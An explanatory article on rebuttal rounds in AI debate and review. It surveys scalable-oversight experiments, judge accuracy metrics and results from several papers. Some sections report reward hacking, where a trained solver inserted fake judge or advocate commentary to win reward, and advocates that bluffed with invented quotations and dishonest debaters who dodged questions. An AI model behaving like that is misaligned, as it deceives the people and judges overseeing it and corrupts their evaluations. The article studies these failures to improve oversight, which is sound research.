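# Rebuttal Rounds in AI Review: When a Second Exchange Helps and When to Stop

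## What is a rebuttal round in AI review?

AI review means using language models to check work, such as a change to a program, a solution to a math problem, or an answer to a question about a long document. In the simplest version, one model reads the work and gives a verdict. In a more careful version, a second model argues against that verdict, and a third party, either another model or a person, reads both sides and decides. A rebuttal round lets the two models answer each other before that decision.

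Papers use different names for the parts of a review. The *original position* is the first judgment or answer under review, and also the model that defends it, which papers call the proposer, the generator or the reviewer. The *advocate* argues against the original position. Papers mostly call this role the critic, and some critics are allowed to agree. The *judge* reads the exchange and decides. The original position and the advocate's first challenge make up the *first exchange*. A *second exchange* adds one more reply from each side, while a *one-sided rebuttal* adds a reply from only one side. At any point the system can instead *escalate* by handing the case to a more capable or more expensive reviewer, often a human.

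### One finding, from flag to verdict

In an invented example, a programmer submits a function that averages a customer's order values by dividing their sum by their number. An AI reviewer flags it, and its original position is that an empty list would make the function divide by zero and crash the program. The advocate looks for a reason to doubt this and quotes a line from the order-history page, which calls the function, that first checks that the list isn't empty. The first exchange ends there, and a judge ruling at this point would probably reject the finding.

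The reviewer replies that the nightly export job also calls the function without a check, and quotes that line too. If the judge rules at this point, the case has had a one-sided rebuttal. If the advocate may also reply, the case gets a full second exchange. The advocate might concede. It might find that the export job only loads customers with at least one order, in which case the crash can't occur and the judge should dismiss the finding. Or it might repeat, more firmly, that the order-history page has a guard. The judge then upholds the finding, dismisses it, or escalates to the engineer who maintains the export job.

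The reviewer's reply was useful because it quoted a line of code, which the judge can check by opening the file. A line of code, an input that makes the program fail and a calculation are all *checkable evidence*. A reply saying that empty lists are a well-known hazard would have taken about as much effort to write but wouldn't have helped the judge decide.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a working system with a rebuttal round. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer inspects it, and a critic audits the review. The reviewer then responds to the critic, and the two go back and forth over the text of the review. The main agent doesn't edit the code until they have a consistent review. The system has no separate judge.

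### Where the idea came from

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a human judge, because people can't reward good behavior on tasks too hard for them to assess. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the winner of this zero-sum game. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said only experiments could show where it holds.

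Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The verdict flips with each reply, and a judge who stopped early could have felt quite sure and been wrong. So in their version the debate ends when one agent no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

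The paper also has a mathematical argument for longer exchanges. Replace the judge with a fast procedure $H$ that outputs yes or no. A judge working alone computes $H(q)$ on the question $q$. With one agent supplying an argument $x$, the answer is yes if $\exists x\, H(q,x)$: some argument satisfies the judge. An opponent makes this $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, so the argument has to survive every objection $y$. One more reply gives

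$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\; H(q,x,y,z).$$

In the code example, $x$ is the reported crash, $y$ is the guard on the order-history page, and $z$ is the unguarded export job. The finding stands if the reviewer can answer any defense the advocate can raise. Each extra turn moves the game up one level in a hierarchy of harder problem classes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This assumes that both sides play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy.

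*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes early tests at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. When that happened, being able to reply did little to help the honest debater.

Courts have long had a rule for this problem. In US federal civil cases, a rebuttal expert's evidence must be intended "solely to contradict or rebut evidence on the same subject matter" as the other side's. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2018), in a suit over medical care in prison, explains that the rule stops plaintiffs from holding material back until the defense has revealed its case. The judge kept one doctor's report because it attacked the opposing experts'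 opinions. He struck out a nurse practitioner's report, which said of those experts only that she had read two of them, and otherwise made a new case. By the same standard, the reviewer in the code example may cite the export job, since it bears on whether callers guard against empty lists, but may not use its reply to raise an unrelated security flaw that the advocate will have no turn to answer.

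### Who speaks when

In a *sequential* exchange, each side reads everything said so far before it writes. In a *simultaneous* exchange, both sides write at the same time, knowing only the earlier rounds. If the second exchange in the code example is simultaneous, the reviewer cites the export job while the advocate, unaware of this, uses its reply to strengthen the point about the order-history page. The judge is left with an objection that may be decisive or may have an easy answer that the advocate had no chance to give.

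*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used simultaneous turns in all three rounds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously and then took turns until the judge ended the session. Even when they took turns, the judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had been submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were.

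Simultaneous turns treat both sides the same, while sequential turns give one side the last word, which can be an advantage. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two players revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a judge who couldn't see the rest. When the players had to commit to their answers in advance, the honest player won 87.4% of games moving first and 90.4% moving second. Without that commitment, the gap was much wider, at 67.4% moving first and 81.5% moving second. Besides simultaneous turns, they suggested playing each debate twice with the order swapped, or giving one side a handicap as Go players do.

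The evidence on whether speaking order affects language models' judgments is mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared simultaneous with sequential debates and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. But in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Kenton named "which debater had the last word" among the inconsequential features that sway models. Both could be true if the last word changes individual verdicts in both directions and the effects on accuracy roughly cancel.

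*Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure (2015) sets up a one-sided rebuttal: the government argues, the defense argues, and the government rebuts. The drafters wanted defendants to hear the case for conviction before deciding whether and how to answer it. This order is fair only if the rebuttal raises nothing new. If it raises something new, the judge can let the defense reply. An appeal opinion on FindLaw describes a 2006 drug trial in which the judge did this after deciding that the government had raised a new theory in its rebuttal.

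### Who argues for what, and whether they may give in

Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, assigned one debater to defend the right answer to a reading-comprehension question and the other to defend a wrong one. Assigning sides makes the experiment clean, but a deployed advocate doesn't know in advance whether the finding it is given is mistaken. Other designs give the debaters more choice. Irving and colleagues let both agents argue for the same answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added an "open" debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own and the other has to oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree.

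The prompt's wording alone can move an advocate between these roles. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on scores from another model, and tried two prompts for the critic. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution, whatever its merits.

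The comparison condition also depends on how sides are assigned. To measure what an opponent adds, Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues to the judge unopposed. They made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case stand-in for training on ratings from people who can't tell true answers from plausible ones. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat. In *open consultancy*, the consultant picks its own answer. Kenton and colleagues' model picked correctly on 88% of questions about a supplied article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images, so a judge who always trusted it would score well above 50%. A debate that beats ordinary consultancy may therefore not beat open consultancy,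 which Elasky and colleagues used.

Review protocols also differ in how they handle concessions. Barnes and colleagues had each debater either cede an objection, which then became part of its argument, or challenge it, which limited the next round to that objection. This narrowed the debate to the points actually in dispute. Elasky and colleagues allowed no change of position once the debate had begun. Qiu and Gill required the reviewer and the critic to converge, so at least one of them usually has to change position. A concession is useful to a judge when a fact forced it, as when the advocate looks at the export job and finds no guard, but it is worth very little from a model that gives in whenever someone contradicts it.

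### What the judge sees

In the reading-comprehension experiments, the judge could not read the story, but debaters could quote from it. A tool marked the quotes that matched the text, and Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only those. Under Michael and colleagues' limits, a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story, so another round could give the judge new evidence even if neither side argued well.

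Elasky and colleagues worked on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge has the whole problem and the proposed answer from the start. More speeches can then only direct the judge's attention to what is already there. Code review is usually closer to this second case, provided the judge has the whole codebase. A judge who gets only the changed lines can't see the export job unless the reviewer quotes it. In most of these experiments, the models also reasoned in private before speaking, and the judge read only the public part.

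### One reply or two

| Study | First exchange | What comes after it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Both sides open at once | Both reply in turn until the judge stops | Human without the story |
| Khan and colleagues | Both sides open at once | Two more rounds, both sides at once | Model or human without the story |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Both sides open, at once or in turn | Two more rounds from both sides | Weaker or equal model |
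| Elasky and colleagues | Answer, then the critic's stance | Both sides speak at once | Weaker model |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Solution, then critique | The solver alone replies | Weaker model |
| Qiu and Gill | Review, then critique | Reviewer revises, critic checks again | Nobody: the pair must agree |

The meaning of "round" varies between papers. Khan and colleagues define a round as one speech from each side, while Qiu and Gill's round includes a review and the critique of it. The "additional debate round" that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2026 is a one-sided rebuttal, in which only the solver speaks, to answer the critique. A good result for it doesn't show that the advocate should get another turn.

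Simultaneous openings create a second mismatch. When both sides open at once, neither has read the other's opening, so replies begin only in the second round. A critic who has read the solution is already replying in its first speech. Cutting a debate from two rounds to one therefore removes every reply if the openings are simultaneous, but only the later replies if the critic has read the solution first.

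### Debate before a judge, and discussion that ends in a vote

Many papers use "debate" for a procedure in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise, and take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, and the two can fail in quite different ways. Suppose five copies review the averaging function and two of them notice the export job. If the other three talk them out of it, the vote is unanimous and the result omits the unguarded call. In a debate before a judge, the advocate can be just as persuasive, but the reviewer doesn't have to convince the advocate, and the judge can still read the quoted line.

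Qiu and Gill's system gives participants opposed roles, as in a debate, but its output depends on their agreeing, as in a discussion. That leaves it open to *false consensus*, agreement that the evidence doesn't support.

### Measuring whether the judge got it right

*Judge accuracy* is the share of cases the judge decides correctly. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues average the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer with its accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second scores 60%.

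Accuracy is a good measure when right and wrong answers are equally common, as they were in that experiment, but in code review they rarely are. Suppose a reviewer raises 100 findings, 80 of them real bugs and 20 mistakes. Judge A upholds nearly everything, including 78 of the real bugs and 18 of the mistakes. Judge B upholds 64 real bugs and 4 mistakes.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs upheld (true positives, TP) | 78 | 64 |
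| Real bugs dismissed (false negatives, FN) | 2 | 16 |
| Mistakes upheld (false positives, FP) | 18 | 4 |
| Mistakes dismissed (true negatives, TN) | 2 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.15 | 0.51 |

A *false positive* here is a mistaken finding that the judge upholds. Elasky and colleagues use the term for a wrong answer that the judge endorses. Judge A upholds 18 of 20 mistaken findings, a false positive rate of 90%, and Judge B upholds 4 of 20, a rate of 20%, even though the two judges have the same accuracy.

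*Macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for real bugs and mistaken findings, can distinguish the two judges. The F1 score for real bugs is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, which is 0.89 for Judge A and 0.86 for Judge B. Replacing $TP$ with $TN$ gives the score for mistaken findings, which is 0.17 for Judge A and 0.62 for Judge B. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because an exchange can make a judge more inclined to agree in general, which would raise accuracy whenever most answers are right.

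The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) puts all four counts into one formula, a shorthand for the one in *Comparative analysis of integrative classification methods for multi-omics data*:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FN\cdot FP}{\sqrt{R\cdot M\cdot U\cdot D}}$$

Among the findings, $R$ is the number of real bugs and $M$ is the number of mistakes. The judge upholds $U$ findings and dismisses $D$.

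The coefficient runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). For Judge A, the numerator is 78 × 2 − 2 × 18 = 120 and the denominator is the square root of 80 × 20 × 96 × 4, about 784, which gives 0.15. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because it is high only when the judge does well on all four counts. Kenton and colleagues used it in 2026 because a model in training can learn to fool the judge into accepting wrong answers when it acts as a solver, or into rejecting right ones when it acts as a critic, and MCC falls in both cases.

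## Does a rebuttal change the judge's verdict?

The direct test is to hold the models fixed, show a judge the same case with and without the rebuttals, and count how many verdicts change. Many debate experiments instead compare a whole debate with no debate, so any gain could come entirely from the opening speeches.

### Early experiments on reading comprehension

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a second turn helps human judges. Their earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), had given readers one argument for each of two possible answers, with no benefit. For the second study, they hired professional writers to rebut those arguments. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments.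 They had up to five minutes for each answer and could consult the story.

One payment scheme rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Under it, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges read the counter-arguments. The share rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, in the control condition, where judges saw quoted snippets and no arguments, so most of the four-point gain can't be credited to the rebuttal. Under a looser scheme, the share barely changed in either condition.

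Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge and got much better results. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, against 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help, and human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60%. These figures come from three-round debates, so they don't show what the later rounds contributed. In their separate test with up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the weaker judges, fell significantly after the second round.

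It is surprising that debate did not improve with more rounds, because each extra round lets the debaters quote more of a story that the judge can't read. Khan and colleagues inferred that the debater with the wrong answer grew more persuasive as the rounds went on, and they noticed that the debater with the right answer often chose poor quotes. Consultancy did improve with more rounds. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge, which could question the consultant between rounds, became less inclined to agree with it.

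In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one and found no significant effect on judge accuracy. Both sides opened simultaneously in their main setup, so the one-turn debates contained no replies.

### Five pairs of models, with and without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the next grid exactly. Every verdict can be graded because hidden tests or an exact match check whether an answer is right.

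In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the answer, a second copy of it was the advocate, and a weaker model was the judge. In the openings-only condition, the judge ruled right after the advocate agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. In a full debate, each side gave two more speeches before the ruling.

Full debate beat open consultancy on three pairings, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points of macro-F1, which weighs right and wrong answers equally. On the other two pairings, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was significant. With a simpler judge prompt, one of the 14.0-point gains shrank to 7.3 because the judge did better at consultancy, so the gains on the three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

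Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong answers. On the two Qwen code pairings, Elasky and colleagues replaced the advocate with a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. This didn't reliably help, so the amount of text doesn't explain the improvement.

Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals. On the three pairings that had gained, openings-only and full debate gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the number of changed verdicts and the change in error rate that they report.

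| Debater / judge | Cases | Same verdict with and without rebuttals | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 120 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 119 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 976 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 982 | 93.6% | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 988 | 86.6% | 67 | 65 |

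The first three rows show the pairings where debate helped. Across their 1,215 cases, the rebuttals changed 44 verdicts, 19 from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. With rebuttals, the Qwen pairing used about twice as many tokens per case as with openings only.

The last row is different, because the rebuttals changed 132 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to accepting it. As a share of all cases, wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, while right answers that it rejected fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The rebuttals made the judge more lenient but hardly changed its error rate. A team that minds merging broken code more than it minds a needless second look would be worse off with this exchange.

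### When the advocate's opening helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions. The advocate must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check what the advocate says, by tracing the code or working through the grid, rather than merely summarize it as testimony.

The two pairings where debate failed did not meet the first condition, because the advocate had little or no advantage over its judge at classifying answers. The gpt-oss advocate was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen advocate was only 0.7 points better. Meeting this condition takes more than being better at checking answers than at producing them, which is common in models and was true in all five pairings. In the three successful pairings, a judge that had seen the advocate's opening scored within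 3 points of the advocate, with or without rebuttals.

Changing the judge gives some further support. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model on the existing transcripts of the larger Qwen pairing. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because a judge that could already classify the answers well had less to learn from the advocate.

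For the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' responses on the code problems and all their responses on the puzzles. The table shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Openings only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
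| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

On the two failing pairings, the judge checked much less once an advocate had spoken. It checked more with the rebuttals than without them, especially in the last row, but its decisions were no better. The code samples were small, with margins of error of 10 to 13 points on each figure, and no human checked the reviewer's labels. The fall from 67% to 16% is too large to be sampling error, but the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

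One of the programming problems shows how the judge checks the advocate's claim. It asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The submitted program refused inputs with $s < n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. When the judge saw only the answer, it ran the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the advocate pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked through $n=3$, $s=3$, saw that no tree with three nodes has a sum below 5, and rejected the program.

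The other problem went to a gpt-oss judge. The program was right for every positive input but printed 4 for $n=0$, where the correct output is 1. The advocate raised this input in its final speech, though it said the program printed 0, which would also be wrong. The judge responded with a table that showed a special case for $n=0$, which the code doesn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A failing input is about the best checkable evidence a rebuttal can offer, but it made no difference here because the judge didn't run the program on it.

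### Why the rebuttals had so little left to do

In the successful pairings, the advocate disagreed with the original position in only 21 to 30% of cases. When it did disagree, it was right 85 to 97% of the time. A judge that had read and checked the objection would usually have reached the right verdict already, so there were few verdicts left for a reply to correct.

Most of the remaining errors seem to have been of another kind, false consensus, in which the advocate had missed the flaw too. After the openings, nearly all of the Gemini and Opus judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted, at 9.2% and 19.2% of cases. The advocates had wrongly agreed with the original position at about the same rates, 8.3% and 20.2%. Two more speeches from each side won't help in these cases, because both sides are defending the same wrong answer.

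Some of the harm came from the judge. In one full debate on the larger Qwen pairing, the program was correct and both sides said so. The judge then claimed that the code corrupts a list by writing to position −1, although the line above prevents that. Elasky and colleagues suspect the cause was their prompt, which pressed the judge to be skeptical and to build an independent check. With those instructions removed, full debate scored 0.847, the same as openings only. The slight loss from rebuttals on this pairing may therefore be an effect of the prompt.

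### Are rebuttals useless, then?

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude only that, in the domains they tested and with models not trained to debate, the advocate's first message already contained the useful information.

The experiment tested only five pairings. Both conditions held for three of them and neither held for the other two, so the results don't show whether one condition would be enough. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference. Judges also differ in ways that are hard to predict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's.

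The full debates also added two rounds of speeches together. If the first added round helped and the second hurt, a comparison of four extra speeches with none would not reveal this. An experiment on a single second exchange would need a condition with only one added round.

The tasks were also unusually clear-cut. Elasky and colleagues chose them because each answer is definitely right or wrong, after running into problems with BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. In earlier debates on those tasks, the judge's false positive rate had reached 90%, against 30% when it saw the answer alone, and they traced this to faulty tests and unclear specifications. They audited all 1,140 tasks and flagged problems in 646. One specification called both ends of a date range inclusive, but its test expected a count one day short. Both debaters followed the specification and the judge sided with them, but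 the test marked them wrong. In ordinary code review, people often disagree about what the code is supposed to do. A reply that quotes the relevant requirement might help a lot there, but these experiments don't cover such cases.

The most important limitation is that every case got rebuttals, including the 70 to 79% on the successful pairings in which the two sides agreed from the start. An average over all cases could hide a real benefit in the disputed ones.

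The published counts limit how much rebuttals could have helped on disputed cases. On the three successful pairings, the advocate disagreed in about 282 cases, and the rebuttals corrected 19 verdicts in total. If all 19 corrections fell among the disputed cases and all 25 spoiled verdicts fell elsewhere, the gain on disputed cases would be just under 7 percentage points. The real gain is almost certainly lower, since it would be odd if none of the spoiled verdicts were in disputed cases. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 21 points on each of the two failing pairings. That ceiling is very generous, but it leaves much more room for a well-chosen rebuttal to help.

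There are also two cases in which the original side's reply gave the judge the correction it needed, and the advocate then only repeated its mistake. In one, the advocate had simulated a correct program by hand and forgotten to update a counter, and the reply pointed out the missing step. In the other, a puzzle, the advocate had misread a 6 in the answer grid as a 7, and the reply quoted the row again. Two transcripts are weak evidence, but they support a one-sided rebuttal more than a full second exchange.

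### Other experiments that vary the number of rounds

Some recent results favor more rounds. The clearest is in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where the judge's agreement score rose from 0.696 after one round to 0.733 after three, then slipped with further rounds.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, also report a benefit, though theirs is less convincing. Their system looks for hateful posts that combine an image with text. One model argues that a post is hateful, another defends it, and a third decides. Accuracy was 78.0% with one round of argument, 77.7% with two, 80.0% with three and 77.8% with four. Sun and colleagues describe this as improvement up to three rounds, but the second round didn't help, the fourth undid the gain, and the figures come from single runs, so the peak at three could easily be noise. On a second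 dataset, two rounds did best, beating one round by 0.2 points.

In the same system, the choice of which posts to send to the longer argument mattered more than the number of rounds. The system sends a post there only if a first scan finds no open sign of hate and a closer look then finds a possible hidden one, which was the case for 250 of 1,172 test posts. When Sun and colleagues forced every post through the longer argument, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 74.5%, a drop more than twice the largest difference between any two numbers of rounds.

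A second round made essay grading much worse in *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In this system, one model lists an essay's strengths, another lists its weaknesses, and a judge scores each trait, such as organization or word choice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human graders and 0 is no better than chance, adding a second round to the paper's recommended layout cut agreement on organization from 0.64 to 0.24 in one set of essays, and on word choice from 0.65 to 0.37 in the other. Agreement fell for eight of the ten trait scores and rose slightly for the other two.

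Keramati and colleagues guess that longer debates drift and become inconsistent, which misleads the judge. They reviewed the wrong scores from their ordinary one-round system and found that in about a third, the judge had adopted a debater's framing without checking the essay. In one case, the judge called an essay disjointed although it was clearly ordered throughout. Elasky and colleagues saw the same failure in their weaker judges. It is harder to avoid in essay grading because no failing input can settle a dispute about an essay.

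*ARGORA* (2026) describes a system that can repeat its whole discussion up to three times. Extra rounds helped in isolated cases but not consistently, and a single round often gave the best result.

The largest reported gain from added rounds involves very weak judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), two models judged the same pair of responses and argued over the verdict for up to three rounds. When the small Qwen3-1.7B argued with the much stronger GLM-5.1, measured accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. When the two models came from the same family or were both among the strongest, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5 points.

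The software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for response A and kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the 31.7 points may therefore come from the small model later producing a readable verdict. The paper treats the result as only suggestive. Even without this flaw, the result would not show whether the small model had followed the argument or just copied the stronger model.

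The kind of exchange may matter to a weak judge as much as its length. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which the two sides work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The experiment didn't vary the number of rounds, so it can't show that a weak judge needs more of them. Better evidence on that point comes from Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that an extra reply from the solver during training helped more when the judge was weaker.

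## Does a rebuttal help when the judge is weak or models are trained to win?

The experiments above tested whether rebuttals helped a judge grade whatever answer a model gave. Verdicts are often also used to influence which answers a system gives. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), the judge's verdict is the reward, so training makes a model more likely to give answers the judge accepts. A coding system can do something similar without training by writing ten versions of a patch and submitting the one its AI reviewer rates highest.

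Selecting the judge's favorite answer and training a model on the judge's scores both favor answers that the judge mistakenly rates too highly. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem, and a rebuttal would change the judge's opinion of only one. If that solution is wrong and is the judge's favorite, the rebuttal changes the answer the user gets, even though it changes only 2% of verdicts. The judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the model learns to write more answers like the favorite. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the reward keeps rising because the model exploits errors in the judge, while the work gets no better. Elasky and colleagues, whose rebuttals changed few verdicts, note that their setup couldn't detect any value rebuttals might have in training.

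A judge that reasons before it rules offers some protection, but not enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with a reasoning judge scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge, unlike models trained with an ordinary judge. But the successful models had learned to write adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark judged by a model.

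### Debaters trained to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to win two-turn debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

Arnesen and colleagues included a comparison condition called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads speeches for both answers but neither side has seen the other's, so nobody refutes anything. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that reading both sides mattered more than reading their rebuttals. Because the researchers assigned each debater its answer, they could measure only the judge's verdicts, not whether a model trained to win debates gives better answers of its own.

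### Training a solver against an advocate

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training a solver, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

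They compared three arrangements, in which the judge read the solution alone, the solution and an advocate's critique, or the solution, the critique and the solver's reply. The judge voted eight times on each case, so if six votes favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the advocate's was 0.25. One model played both roles under different prompts and learned from both. A comparison run based the reward on the true answers, which the other runs used only to measure progress.

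Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the solver's first answer. The critique and the reply are meant to make the reward more accurate, so even a dishonest critique is acceptable if it leads to better first answers. This goal differs from that of a review system, where people may act on the critique itself.

When the judge read only solutions, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add fake commentary from the judge or the advocate, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With an advocate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly constant for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

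| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The advocate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more about stability. A team without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so it doesn't know when to stop.

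They estimate a 99.87% probability that the critique raised peak accuracy, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on three runs without an advocate, four with one, and a single run on true answers.

### The reply helped only a weakened judge

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding the solver's reply did not help. The critique already kept the judge's performance steady, so the reply could add little.

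Kenton and colleagues then turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to under fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. This time the reply helped, and the judge's performance held up best with both the critique and the reply, less well with the critique alone, and worst with only the solution. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, a solver trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained under the standard judge with the critique alone.

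They had predicted this, on the theory that a judge unable to solve a problem has to rely on what the debaters tell it. The result fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because adding the reply also gave the judge more text, gave the solver the last word, and changed the judge's instructions. The critique-only instructions included a warning that the advocate looks for flaws even in correct solutions. The instructions for rounds with a reply added a warning that the solver defends even wrong solutions, and a direction to ignore who spoke last. A run with a second critique in place of the reply would help separate these effects.

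The training method, at least, did not favor the longer exchange. It trained on one randomly chosen turn per problem, so the solver's first answer was used about half the time without a reply and only a third of the time with one. Accuracy was still higher with the reply.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. The advocate mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge, making up quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it also used emphatic, accusatory language, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply. The reply may have helped because it can easily expose an invented quotation, which the judge can check against the original solution, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

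Some errors may be impossible to correct with a reply. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the advocate, this time with the true answers. The advocate learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect the judge was too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade.

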